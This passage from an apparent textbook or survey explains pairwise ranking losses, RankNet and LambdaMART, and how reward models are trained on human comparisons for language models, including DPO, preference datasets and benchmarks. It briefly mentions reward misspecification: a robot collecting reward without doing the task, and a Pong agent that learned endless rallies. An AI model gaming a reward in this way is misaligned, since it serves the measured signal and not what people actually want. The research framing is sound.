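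The table gives the three losses for different gaps. A negative gap means that the model has the two items in the wrong order.

| Gap t in favour of the chosen item | Logistic (RankNet) | Hinge | Exponential (RankBoost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.37 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1.31 | 2 | 2.7 |
| −5 | 5.01 | 6 | 148 |

The exponential loss is the most sensitive to mistakes in the data. Suppose a worker clicks on the wrong answer for an easy pair, so the gap is −5. Under the exponential loss, this answer pushes on the scores as hard as 148 pairs whose scores are equal. Under the logistic loss it pushes as hard as two such pairs, and under the hinge loss as hard as one. Other versions fall in between. The *Yahoo! Learning to Rank Challenge Overview* lists GBRank, which squares the hinge loss and so would give a loss of 36 at this gap.

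The hinge loss is zero once the chosen item is a full point ahead, so pairs that the model already orders clearly have no further effect on training. The drawback is that the gap between two scores does not reveal how often people prefer one item to the other. If people choose A over B with probability p, and they answer often enough, the logistic loss is smallest when the gap is log(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds. The exponential loss is smallest at half that, so one can still recover p by doubling the gap first. *Additive Logistic Regression* (Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2000) had already connected boosting, the family of methods to which RankBoost belongs, with fitting probabilities. For the hinge loss, the best gap for a single pair is 1 whenever p is above one half and below 1, whether the pair splits 51 to 49 or 99 to 1. *Sparseness vs Estimating Conditional Probabilities* (Bartlett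 and Tewari, 2007) shows that a classifier of this kind cannot both ignore some of its data in this way and estimate every probability.

With three or more items, the hinge loss can even fail to recover their order. For example, people might choose A over B 70% of the time, B over C 55% of the time and A over C 74% of the time, judging each pair equally often. These figures fit the Bradley–Terry model, and the logistic loss recovers gaps of 0.85 between A and B and 0.20 between B and C. For each pair alone, the hinge loss is smallest at a gap of exactly 1, but the three gaps cannot all be 1 because the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two. The total hinge loss is smallest when B and C are tied one point below A. Lowering C below B would reduce the loss for that pair but increase the loss for A and C by more.

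In *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization*, Gao and Zhou (2012) study items that are each good or bad with some probability, and training pairs that consist of one good and one bad item. They prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, minimising the logistic or exponential loss leads to the best possible ranking, while minimising the hinge loss can fail to do so. The setting matters because pairs made in this way always fit the Bradley–Terry formula. Gao and Zhou note that earlier work found that all three losses can fail when the data for each query are instead a weighted network of preferences.

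### The experiments of 2005

Burges and colleagues first tried RankNet on artificial data, where they knew the correct order. Each item was a list of 50 random numbers. One set of labels came from a neural network with random weights and ten hidden units. The other came from a random polynomial, the average of a linear, a quadratic and a cubic term. They sorted the random network's outputs into six levels of relevance and made training pairs from items at different levels.

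They then trained a linear scoring model and a two-layer network with five hidden units, and counted how many pairs of new items each model ordered correctly.

| Training examples | Random network, linear model | Random network, two layers | Polynomial, linear model | Polynomial, two layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82.39% | 82.29% | 59.63% | 59.54% |
| 500 | 88.86% | 88.80% | 66.68% | 66.97% |
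| 2,500 | 89.91% | 96.94% | 68.30% | 68.56% |
| 12,500 | 90.06% | 97.67% | 69.00% | 69.27% |

On the random network's labels, the second layer made no difference until there were 2,500 examples, when it removed most of the remaining errors. It hardly helped with the polynomial. By a rough calculation, a model that learned only the polynomial's linear term would get about 70% of pairs right, so the two-layer network probably learned little else. Training with a ranking loss can only produce scores that the model can express and has enough data to learn.

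Training on ties had a small effect here. Using the polynomial and 5,000 examples, Burges and colleagues got 69.0% of pairs right without ties and 68.8% when they added about 20,000 tied pairs with a target of 0.5.

The main test used data from a commercial search engine, with 17,004 queries and up to 1,000 pages for each. The network took 569 features per page as input. Two thirds of the queries were for training, which gave about 3.5 million pairs. Half of the rest were for choosing the best version of each model, and the other half were for testing it.

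They measured the results with NDCG, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain. It gives a ranked list a score between 0 and 1 and attaches most weight to the top. A page with rating r in position j contributes

(2^r − 1) / log(1 + j).

The numerator rises steeply with the rating, from 1 for a page rated 1 to 31 for a page rated 5. The denominator reduces the value of pages further down. NDCG is the sum of the contributions of the top pages, here the first 15, divided by the sum for the best possible order. Three pages rated 5, 3 and 1 have an NDCG of 1 in that order. Swapping the top two reduces it to 0.75, while swapping the bottom two reduces it only to 0.98.

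| Method | NDCG on the test queries | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| PRank, linear | 0.412 | 11 minutes |
| PRank, large-margin version | 0.454 | 10 hours 23 minutes |
| RankProp | 0.460 | 23 minutes |
| RankNet, linear | 0.477 | 1 hour 7 minutes |
| RankNet, two layers | 0.488 | 5 hours 51 minutes |

PRank learns to sort individual pages into rating levels. RankProp also trains a network on individual pages, but keeps adjusting its targets to reflect the desired order. The two-layer RankNet beat RankProp by 0.028, with margins of error of about ±0.01 that do not overlap. Some of this lead may come from the extra layer, since RankProp had only one. The linear RankNet is the fairer comparison, and it beat RankProp by 0.017, with margins that overlap slightly. The difference between the two versions of RankNet was not statistically significant. All the scores look low partly because only about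 1% of the test pages were rated, and unrated pages counted as worthless even if they were good.

The results are evidence for learning from pairs, but they do not show that the logistic loss is better than its closest alternatives, because Burges and colleagues did not include RankBoost or a pairwise hinge loss in this test.

### Pairs made from ratings

For this experiment, the researchers built pairs from ratings of individual web pages, not from direct comparisons. People had rated pages from 1 (a poor match) to 5 (an excellent match), and the page with the higher rating in each pair was treated as the preferred one. The researchers also added some randomly chosen unrated pages as examples of low relevance.

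Pairs made in this way are easier to learn from than direct human comparisons. They can't form a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, because each page has one rating per query, and they contain no split votes. Except in the test with ties, Burges and colleagues used only targets of 0 and 1, so they never tried the soft targets that their loss allows. However, the pairs inherit any errors in the ratings and leave out how far apart two ratings are, so a 5 against a 1 produces the same target as a 2 against a 1.

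Discarding that information may still be worthwhile if the ratings are noisy. *Prompt-Conditioned FiLM and Multi-Scale Fusion on MedSigLIP for Low-Dose CT Quality Assessment* (2025) describes a model that predicts how people rate the quality of medical scans. In preliminary experiments, training the model with RankNet's loss on pairs of scans worked better than training it with a squared penalty on the difference between its predictions and the average ratings.

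Other developers take their pairs from behaviour, as Joachims did. *Heterogeneous Ranking in Industrial-Scale Recommender Systems* (2026) describes a production recommender system that still uses RankNet's loss, together with other losses. Its engineers pair items that a user saw in the same session, one with positive feedback and one with negative, and filter out noisy combinations.

### LambdaRank and LambdaMART

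RankNet's loss treats a mistake at the top of a list like one at the bottom, which is a drawback for search. In an example from Burges, one relevant page drops from first place to fourth while another, far down the list, rises five places. The number of wrongly ordered pairs falls from 13 to 11, though few users would consider the new order better. NDCG gives more weight to the top of the list, but gradient descent cannot optimize it directly. Burges, Ragno and Le explain in *Learning to Rank with Nonsmooth Cost Functions* that such measures depend on the scores only through the sorted order. A small change in the scores usually leaves that order unchanged, so the gradient is zero.

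LambdaRank keeps RankNet's pushes but multiplies each one by how much NDCG would change if the two pages swapped places. LambdaMART uses the same scaled pushes to train a large collection of decision trees instead of a neural network.

A Microsoft team used LambdaMART models to win Yahoo's 2010 ranking contest, for which 1,055 teams registered. The default ranking method in XGBoost, a widely used software library, is also based on LambdaMART. In a later test on 10,000 search queries, Köppel and colleagues measured an NDCG over the top ten results of 0.476 for LambdaMART and 0.157 for an off-the-shelf version of RankNet. Their own network, which has essentially the same structure as RankNet and also learns from pairs, reached 0.440 with a more modern training method. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from how RankNet was trained.

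LambdaRank's correction uses NDCG, which can only be computed for a list of items with ratings. A judgment about which of two chatbot replies is better provides neither a list nor ratings, and developers of reward models for language models normally use the plain logistic loss.

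## Reward models trained on human comparisons

RankNet's scores put a list in order, but scores can also guide the training of an AI system. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a number, called the reward, for what it does. Training then makes actions that lead to high reward more common. In a video game, the reward can be the points scored. For a robot scrambling an egg, nobody knows how to write a suitable reward formula, and a rough one may let the robot collect reward without scrambling the egg well.

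Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, learned the reward from pairwise comparisons instead.

### Comparing clips of behaviour

People watched two clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one. They could also call the clips equal, which gave a target of 0.5, or decline to compare them, in which case the researchers dropped the pair. A neural network predicted a reward r for every step of a clip, and the clip's score was the sum of these rewards:

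R = r_1 + r_2 + … + r_k.

The Bradley–Terry formula then turned the difference between the two clips' scores into P, the probability that a person prefers clip 1.

A human comparison does not identify which step made a clip better. If a person prefers clip 1, the loss pushes the reward of every step in clip 1 up and the reward of every step in clip 2 down, all equally strongly. Over many comparisons, a step that is common in both preferred and rejected clips is pushed in both directions, while one that appears mainly in preferred clips ends up with a high reward.

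Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people make careless mistakes even when one clip is obviously better. This changes the predicted probability from P to 0.9 × P + 0.05, which always lies between 5% and 95%. If someone clicks on the wrong clip when the scores differ by 10, the plain logistic loss is about 10, and its gradient with respect to the scores is almost at its maximum size. With the 10% allowance, the loss is at most −log 0.05 = 3.0, and the gradient is less than a thousandth as large.

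The researchers collected 700 human comparisons for each of eight simulated robot tasks and 5,500 for each of seven Atari games. Each comparison took three to five seconds on average, so a task needed between half an hour and five hours of human time. Every task had a known reward, which the researchers withheld from the system but could use to check the results. They also ran the method with comparisons from a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward.

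On the robot tasks, human answers were usually only slightly less useful than the program's, and at worst half as efficient. Among the Atari games, the system trained on human answers never got past the first level of Qbert, but in the driving game Enduro it did better than a system trained on the true reward, because people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking another car. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, for which no reward formula existed, using 900 comparisons that they made themselves in under an hour.

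People had to keep comparing clips throughout training. When they compared only clips from the start, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. Early clips show only unskilled play, so they give little information about what good play looks like.

Christiano and colleagues preferred comparisons to scores mainly because they found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily, especially on the robot tasks. When they tested learning from scores, a program rather than people supplied them. It gave the true total reward of each clip, and the network learned to predict this total by minimizing squared error. On the robot tasks, this worked much worse than learning from the program's comparisons.

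The totals contain more information than comparisons computed from them, so the advantage of comparisons must come from how the network learns. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the rewards varied so much in size that the totals were hard to predict. In the Atari games, where clipping the rewards had avoided this problem, neither method was consistently better. The experiment therefore supports comparisons as a training signal, but it does not show whether people are better at comparing than at scoring.

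### One score for a prompt and a reply

A language model reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. To turn it into a reward model, developers replace the last layer, which produces these probabilities, with one that has a single output. The network reads a prompt followed by a reply, and its output at the end is the reply's score. This is still the standard design, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey that lists reward models with 350 million to 70 billion parameters. The network has already learned a lot about language from ordinary text, so it only needs to learn from the comparisons which replies people prefer.

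The prompt matters because a good reply to one question can be useless as a reply to another. Developers normally collect comparisons only between replies to the same prompt, because choosing between two poems about autumn is easier than choosing between a poem and tax advice. The comparison graph therefore has a separate part for each prompt, so adding 5 to the score of every reply to one prompt would not change the loss. Only the network's shared parameters connect the scores for different prompts.

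InstructGPT, an OpenAI system that came before ChatGPT, made this kind of training widely known. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors and used some 33,000 prompts to train its reward model. To save time, they showed a contractor between four and nine replies to a prompt and asked for a ranking. A ranking of four replies gives 6 pairs, and a ranking of nine gives 36. (It also cannot contain a preference cycle, whatever the contractor would have said about each pair separately.)

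At first they shuffled all the pairs together, as one would with independent comparisons. The reward model then overfitted in a single pass through the data, fitting the training replies closely but doing worse on new ones. In a ranking of nine, each reply appears in eight pairs, so shuffling leads to up to eight separate updates on the same text. Some pairs also add no new judgement, because someone who ranks A above B and B above C has already put A above C.

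Ouyang and colleagues solved this by putting all the pairs from one ranking into the same batch. They score each reply once, add up the losses for all the pairs, and update the parameters once. Nine replies therefore need nine runs of the network, instead of the 72 needed to process their 36 pairs separately. RankNet similarly adds up the pushes on each web page before an update. Ouyang and colleagues also divide the total loss by the number of pairs. Otherwise, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, prompts with more replies would count for more.

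The final reward model had 6 billion parameters. In a separate experiment, Ouyang and colleagues split the contractors into five groups and trained five reward models, each on the rankings of four groups. The models predicted the choices of contractors in their training groups 72.4% of the time and those of contractors in the held-out group 69.6% of the time. Both figures are close to the rate at which two contractors agreed with each other, about 73%.

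OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring replies. The reward was the score minus a penalty for drifting from the original language model, since a reward model is reliable only for replies similar to those it was trained on. People preferred replies from the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

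### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation uses the same loss but trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the goal of reinforcement learning, which is a high average score minus β times the drift from the original model. The best language model for this goal gives reply y the probability p(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where r(y) is the reply's score, p₀(y) is its original probability, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the score gives r(y) = β × log(p(y)/p₀(y)) + β × log Z. The last term is the same for every reply to a given prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one reply's score from another's. The score gap is then β × [log(p(A)/p₀(A)) − log(p(B)/p₀(B))], which replaces s_A − s_B in the logistic loss. For example, if β is 0.1 and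 training has doubled the probability of A and halved that of B, the gap is 0.1 × log 4 = 0.14, and the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 53%. Training on a choice of A therefore makes A more likely relative to B, and the language model also serves as the scoring model.

### Replacing Bradley–Terry with a classifier

A common way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N replies and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so doubling all of them, or applying any other function that preserves their order, leads to the same choice.

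In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) conclude that a reward model only needs to rank replies in the same order as the true reward, a property they call order consistency, and does not need to predict how often people prefer one reply to another. They propose splitting up the pairs and labeling each reply "won" or "lost". An ordinary classifier learns to predict the label from the prompt and the reply alone, and its log-odds for "won" serve as the score.

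Whether a reply wins depends on its opponent, but if the opponents are random replies to the same prompt, a better reply is more likely to win. A classifier that predicts wins from the prompt and a single reply can therefore preserve the order within each prompt. Any classifier can be used, including a decision tree, so there is no need to train a network on pairs.

Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 training runs. They used six language models, two sets of prompts (one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness), and 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons. In place of human judges, they used an existing reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. Its answers included random errors, which were more frequent when two replies had similar scores. Depending on the setting, 5% to 38% of the answers were wrong. Each newly trained reward model then picked the best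 of 500 replies, and the original reward model scored its pick.

The classifiers generally did better than Bradley–Terry at every amount of data, and their performance fell less as the error rate rose. Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the answers were wrong. The classifiers' overall advantage is a little surprising, because the simulated errors followed the logistic formula exactly, which made Bradley–Terry the correct model for this data. However, Sun and colleagues' theory does not guarantee that the correct model will do better with limited data.

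If two people make independent mistakes at the same rate on every pair, the 73% agreement among OpenAI's contractors implies that each was wrong about 16% of the time. That is above the 10% line and would favour the classifier. However, contractors can also disagree because they have different tastes, which simulated judges don't have.

The argument that only the order of scores matters works for best-of-N but is weaker for reinforcement learning. In the formula for p(y) above, the probability of a reply depends on exp(r(y)/β), so stretching the gaps between scores changes the trained language model even if the order stays the same. A reward model that gets only the order right could therefore make some replies too likely and others not likely enough.

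Sun and colleagues also tested comparisons between replies to different prompts and found that, with 40,000 comparisons, these produced better reward models than comparisons within a prompt. To find out why, they had the original reward model score ten replies to each prompt and built two artificial datasets. One paired the two replies in the middle of the ranking, and the other paired the best with the worst. Comparing across prompts helped a lot when the paired replies were similar in quality and made little difference when they differed widely. Two randomly chosen replies to one prompt were nearly as close in score as the two in the middle, which suggests that many ordinary comparisons are between replies too similar to be informative.

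The simulated judge had a score for every reply, so it could compare a poem with tax advice as easily as one poem with another. People may find it confusing to compare such different replies, or may do so inconsistently, and the experiment cannot show whether the benefit would remain in that case.

### Who writes the labels

In 2025, NVIDIA and the Chinese company Skywork AI released large collections of comparisons that took very different amounts of human work. NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contains 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. People needed a relevant degree to judge scientific questions and work experience as software engineers to judge code. Three to five people judged each pair and wrote a short reason for their choice. They could search the web but not use AI tools. The researchers removed pairs with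 large disagreements and did not train on ties. OpenAI's earlier *WebGPT* (2021), which answered questions using a web browser, had 19,578 comparisons and kept the ties, with a target of 0.5.

Skywork's collection is over 600 times as large as NVIDIA's. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million pairs from public sources and selected 26 million for training. About 1 million of these came from a first stage in which people carefully labelled some pairs and language models labelled others, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples. The other 25 million or so, about 96% of the total, had no human labels at first, and only language models and reward models checked them.

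The share of labels written by AI ranges from none to nearly all across datasets, so a single figure for the field would not mean much. NVIDIA's researchers list nine general-purpose datasets released between 2022 and 2025, including their own. People labelled five of them, GPT-4 labelled two, and the other two combine human and AI labels.

Human labels seem to matter more than their small share of the training data suggests. Liu and colleagues took a reward model with an average benchmark score of about 71 and added training pairs that they had checked in different ways. Checking by language models alone raised the average by only 0.1 points. Checking by people who saw only the conversation and the two replies raised it by 0.4 points, and the gain was 3.2 points when people also had guidelines for each pair, search engines and AI assistants. Most of the benefit here therefore came from slower,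 better-informed checking, rather than from the quick judgements that make comparisons cheap to collect. Quantity did not make up for poor labels either, since adding 12 million unchecked pairs brought no improvement over the starting model.

### Accuracy on current benchmarks

Developers usually test a reward model on pairs or groups of replies in which the correct one is already known, and count how often the model scores it highest. The table compares two Skywork models built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 language model. The older one, from 2024, learned from 80,000 pairs and was still the most downloaded of the reward models examined in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026). The newer one learned from the 26 million pairs and used only the Bradley–Terry loss.

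| Benchmark | Task | 80,000 pairs | 26 million pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Choose the better of two replies | 93.1% | 96.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | Choose the best of four replies | 71.8% | 84.1% |
| PPE Preference | Predict which reply people preferred | 62.2% | 77.3% |
| PPE Correctness | Recognise correct answers | 62.5% | 83.4% |
| RM-Bench | Judge content despite differences in style | 64.7% | 92.8% |
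| JudgeBench | Recognise correct answers to hard questions | 62.9% | 80.0% |

The original RewardBench hardly distinguishes the two models, although the newer one is far ahead everywhere else. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes scores on it as close to saturation. Even in 2024, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results when developers used the models for training. Test questions also leaked into training data, and the developers of the older Skywork model had to remove 4,957 training pairs that overlapped with RewardBench's prompts.

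NVIDIA's best reward models, which had 70 billion parameters and were trained only on human comparisons, scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench. The newer Skywork model beat both scores with about a ninth of the parameters. But these benchmarks mostly test whether a reward model recognises correct answers, which an AI labeller can often check. They reveal less about how well it predicts taste.

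Accuracy is lower when the right answer is whatever a person chose. The newer Skywork model's lowest score in the table is on PPE Preference. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict the preferences of individual users, found that even the best model stayed below 76% in every subject area. (Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable if people disagree or answer inconsistently.)

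The Bradley–Terry loss has held up well against more complicated alternatives. Liu and colleagues compared several reward models built on the same 27-billion-parameter language model and found that none of the versions with a modified loss beat the original on average. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, September 2026) proposed a model that produces a range of possible scores for each reply. The model averaged 66.2 across the paper's benchmarks, ahead of two rivals with similar training data. A 2025 Skywork model that gives each reply a single score had the highest average in the comparison, 76.9, though it was trained on far more data.

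### From benchmark scores to better language models

For mathematics and code, developers can often replace the reward model with a program that checks the answer or runs the code. Most other requests, such as writing an engaging story, have no such check, so training still depends on a learned reward model.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well benchmark scores predict a reward model's usefulness. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts. Most have one right reply and three wrong ones, so guessing on these is right 25% of the time. Others have several equally good answers, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow. On these, a reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring one right answer over another.

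Benchmark scores predicted best-of-N performance well. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 replies to each question from seven other tests, and the correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the picks was 0.87.

Benchmark score was a much weaker guide to how well a reward model worked in reinforcement learning, which was tested with 17 reward models. The language model averaged 54.1 on a set of tests before this training, and a version trained by direct preference optimisation on the same kind of data scored 60.3. Reinforcement learning with the best reward model scored slightly higher. But reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all led to about the same performance, and some of the highest-scoring ones hardly improved the language model.

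The main reason was a mismatch between the reward model and the language model trained with it. Results were much worse when the two came from different starting models, even closely related ones, or when the reward model was trained on a different set of prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and apply it to their own language model and prompts, instead of downloading the finished reward model.

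## What the learned number means

Suppose a reward model scores one reply 3.2 and another 1.2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap of 2 means that people choose the first reply about 88% of the time. Comparisons alone do not show that the second reply is mediocre, or that the first is a big improvement on it.

### Zero and unit

The logistic loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes none of the predictions. A score of 0 therefore does not separate good replies from bad ones. If every reply to a prompt is dangerous, comparisons can show which is the least dangerous, but that reply may still get a high score. Researchers usually pick a zero by convention. Shah and colleagues, for example, require the scores to average zero. One way to give the zero a meaning is to include a reference item in the comparisons, such as a refusal to answer. People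 usually prefer replies that score above the refusal to the refusal itself.

The unit of the scores comes from the noise in people's choices. In the general model of Shah and colleagues, the probability of choosing A over B depends on (s_A − s_B)/σ, where σ is the amount of noise. Doubling both the scores and σ leaves every probability the same, so the two cannot be estimated separately from choices. Developers of reward models in effect set σ to 1. A gap of 1 then means odds of about 2.7 to 1 that a person chooses the higher-scored option, not a fixed amount of benefit. If people kept the same tastes but judged with half the noise, all the fitted gaps would double.

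People differ a lot in how noisy their choices are. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, analysed an experiment in which 25 people repeatedly saw two tilted bars and picked the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true gap was known. Each additional step in the true gap raised the log-odds of a correct choice by 0.45 for the least sensitive person and by 2.70 for the most sensitive, which multiplied the odds by about 1.6 and 15 respectively.

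A learned utility's zero and unit can be arbitrary, as they are in von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, but the unit needs to stay the same from one pair of items to the next.

### Connected comparisons

The learned scores of two items can be compared only if a chain of comparisons links them, because each unconnected group of items has its own arbitrary zero. Replies to different prompts are usually linked only through the reward model's shared parameters. Those links reflect which replies the network treats as similar, not human judgments.

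In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) extend the idea of connectedness to such models. Connectivity is low if two scoring models can nearly agree on the gaps for all the compared pairs but still differ widely in their scores on the replies used for testing. The researchers trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback, using the newer Skywork model from the previous section to supply the correct answers.

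| Training data | Learned score gap | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The first two datasets are mostly about safety, so their comparisons are less informative about the general requests in the test. SHP had the highest connectivity but smaller gaps, which are easier to get wrong. Four datasets are too few to separate the effects of connectivity and gap size, and UltraFeedback also had the advantage of matching the test.

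### Unanimous answers

Suppose ten people compare A and B, and all of them choose A. The total logistic loss keeps falling as the utility gap grows, from 3.1 at a gap of 1 to 0.067 at 5 and 0.0005 at 10, so no finite gap is best. If an eleventh person chooses B, the best gap is log 10, or about 2.3. The same problem of having no finite best gap arises with many items if they fall into two groups and every comparison between the groups favors the same group.

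Burges and colleagues point out that the Bradley–Terry model cannot reproduce even a simple order in which A always beats B, B always beats C and A always beats C. The model gives A's chance of beating B as w_A/(w_A + w_B), which equals 1 only if B's worth, w_B, is zero, but B needs a positive worth to beat C. RankNet can still learn the order, because training only has to push A's score above B's and B's above C's.

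One way to keep the gaps finite is to add half a win to each side before computing log-odds, as Xing does. Ten unanimous answers then give a gap of log(10.5/0.5) = 3.0, while a hundred about the same items give 5.3.

### Choice frequency and strength of preference

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) describes two improvements to a chatbot's reply, one that fixes only an obvious spelling mistake and one that replaces dangerous medical advice with accurate advice. Nearly everyone prefers the improved reply in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model gives both improvements a similar gap in utility, even though the second matters far more.

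In Thurstone's model of noisy impressions, the learned gap between two items is their difference in utility divided by the noise in comparing them. If two replies differ only in one misspelt word, a reader's opinion of the rest cancels out and very little noise remains. A difference in utility of 0.1 with noise of 0.02 gives the same gap as a difference of 100 with noise of 20. A gap therefore measures strength of preference only if the noise is about the same for every pair.

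For ordinary pairs, choices may still partly reflect how strong a preference is. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of chatbot replies twice, three days apart. They preferred the same reply again in 34 of 46 cases (74%) where they had first called it much better, but in only 17 of 29 (59%) where they had called it slightly better. With so few judgements, the difference could easily be due to chance.

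Even if the noise were constant, estimating how often people choose A over B would take several judgements of that pair. Preference datasets usually contain only one comparison of any two replies, as Whitfill and Slocum note. The size of the learned gap in utility between two replies therefore depends heavily on how the network generalises from other pairs.

### When order is enough

Strength of preference doesn't matter for best-of-N sampling, which uses only the order of the scores, but it does matter when outcomes are uncertain. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that must choose between a safe action with a mediocre result and a risky one that usually goes well but is occasionally catastrophic. Suppose the risky action goes well 95% of the time, and the good result has utility 1 and the mediocre one 0. If the catastrophe has utility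 −10, the risky action is worth 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45 on average and is the better choice. If the catastrophe has utility −100, the risky action is worth 0.95 − 5 = −4.05 and the safe one is better. In both cases, people would choose the mediocre result over the catastrophe almost every time, so their choices between results would hardly help to tell whether the catastrophe's utility is −10 or −100.

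The strength of a preference also matters when improving the reply to one prompt makes the reply to another worse. In Whitfill and Slocum's example, language model A corrects a critical medical error, which is worth 100, while model B improves the replies to two other prompts by 0.2 each. Model B wins on two of the three prompts, but model A is much more useful. Such trade-offs occur in real training. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 test comparisons while training a language model with direct preference optimisation. The average loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the prompts ended higher than it started.

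No training method that uses only judgements of which reply is better can always select the best available language model. The proof uses two models that differ on two prompts. Model 1 gives the better reply to the first prompt, and model 2 gives the better reply to the second. Two developers agree on both judgements, but one cares more about the first prompt and so prefers model 1 overall, while the other cares more about the second and prefers model 2. Because their comparisons of replies are identical, any such method returns the same model for both developers, and one of them gets the wrong model.

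The proof is sound, but it assumes answers without noise. If the noise were the same for every pair, repeated answers would reveal the gaps, so the argument also needs the case of the spelling slip. The theorem also covers only comparisons between replies to the same prompt. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's procedure uses only choices, and it yields cardinal utilities because the choices are between gambles. A developer could likewise ask people whether they would rather correct the medical error or improve the other two replies.

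A companion result shows that two sets of scores represent the same preferences between language models exactly when multiplying every score by the same positive number and adding a constant for each prompt turns one set into the other. The constant can differ between prompts because every model has to answer every prompt. Such questions therefore need to establish a common unit across prompts, but not a zero.

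### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum use money as the common unit, asking people for the most they would pay to get the better reply instead of the worse one. Five hired labellers gave over 25,000 of these judgements and reported that each took roughly 6–10% longer than just choosing the better reply. In one pair, with a value of 6.34, one reply listed common data structures and the other was a spreadsheet error message. In another, with a value of 0.13, both replies explained the term "nuclear family" accurately, but one was more formal and informative.

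To learn from these judgements, they replaced the logistic loss with the squared difference between the score gap and the payment. On new pairs, a model trained this way predicted payments with 55.92% lower squared error than one trained only on choices. Some advantage was expected because only the model trained on payments could learn their typical size. The result suggests that the labellers' payments follow a pattern that their choices don't capture, but it doesn't suggest that this pattern is utility.

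Whitfill and Slocum also object to Bradley–Terry because the payments do not follow a logistic distribution. This objection is weak because the model assumes logistic noise in the judgements of each pair and makes no assumption about how gaps vary between pairs.

A more direct test used language models that differed on only three prompts, so that labellers could also choose between whole models. Training on payments favoured the labeller's preferred model in 90.27% of 401 cases, compared with 83.29% for training on choices. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, training on payments was right 92% of the time and training on choices 33%. However, the researchers had piloted several versions of this experiment and expanded one that looked promising, which may have inflated the difference.

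They then trained a full-sized chatbot on each kind of data. Another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, sorted the test pairs by whether the two responses differed in substance or in style.

| Test | Trained on choices | Trained on payments |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks the preferred reply higher | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same test, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same test, differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
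| Same test, differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The pattern fits the theory. Payments hardly changed how many pairs the model got right, but they shifted its successes from style towards pairs that people cared about more. The gains are small, and both models were close to guessing on the basic test. The benefit was much larger in a simulation where an existing reward model supplied exact gaps, which real labellers cannot provide. There, the average reward was 50% higher.

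The labellers' payments were hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum cite economics research that finds no major difference between hypothetical and real payments, but most people in those studies were valuing things other than chatbot replies. Money also measures utility only if each additional dollar is worth the same to the person paying. That is plausible for small sums, but it fails when the stakes are high, because nobody can offer more than they have. A labeller who values a correction to medical advice is also not the patient who might follow the advice.

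A dollar is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one, so one suggestion is to divide each labeller's payments by the standard deviation of those payments. This puts labellers on a similar scale, but it also removes any real difference in how much they care. The labels were fairly noisy. Only one person valued each pair in the training data, and on a small separate set the labellers agreed about 67% of the time. Some values were given relative to a reference improvement instead of in money.

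### Near-even splits

Sometimes people split almost evenly between two replies even though one is much better. For example, the worse reply may be fluent and confident but contain an error that takes ten minutes to find. Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the items are close from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. The Bradley–Terry model assigns a small utility gap in both cases.

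Xing's model of a choice is

log-odds of A over B = default + attention × true gap.

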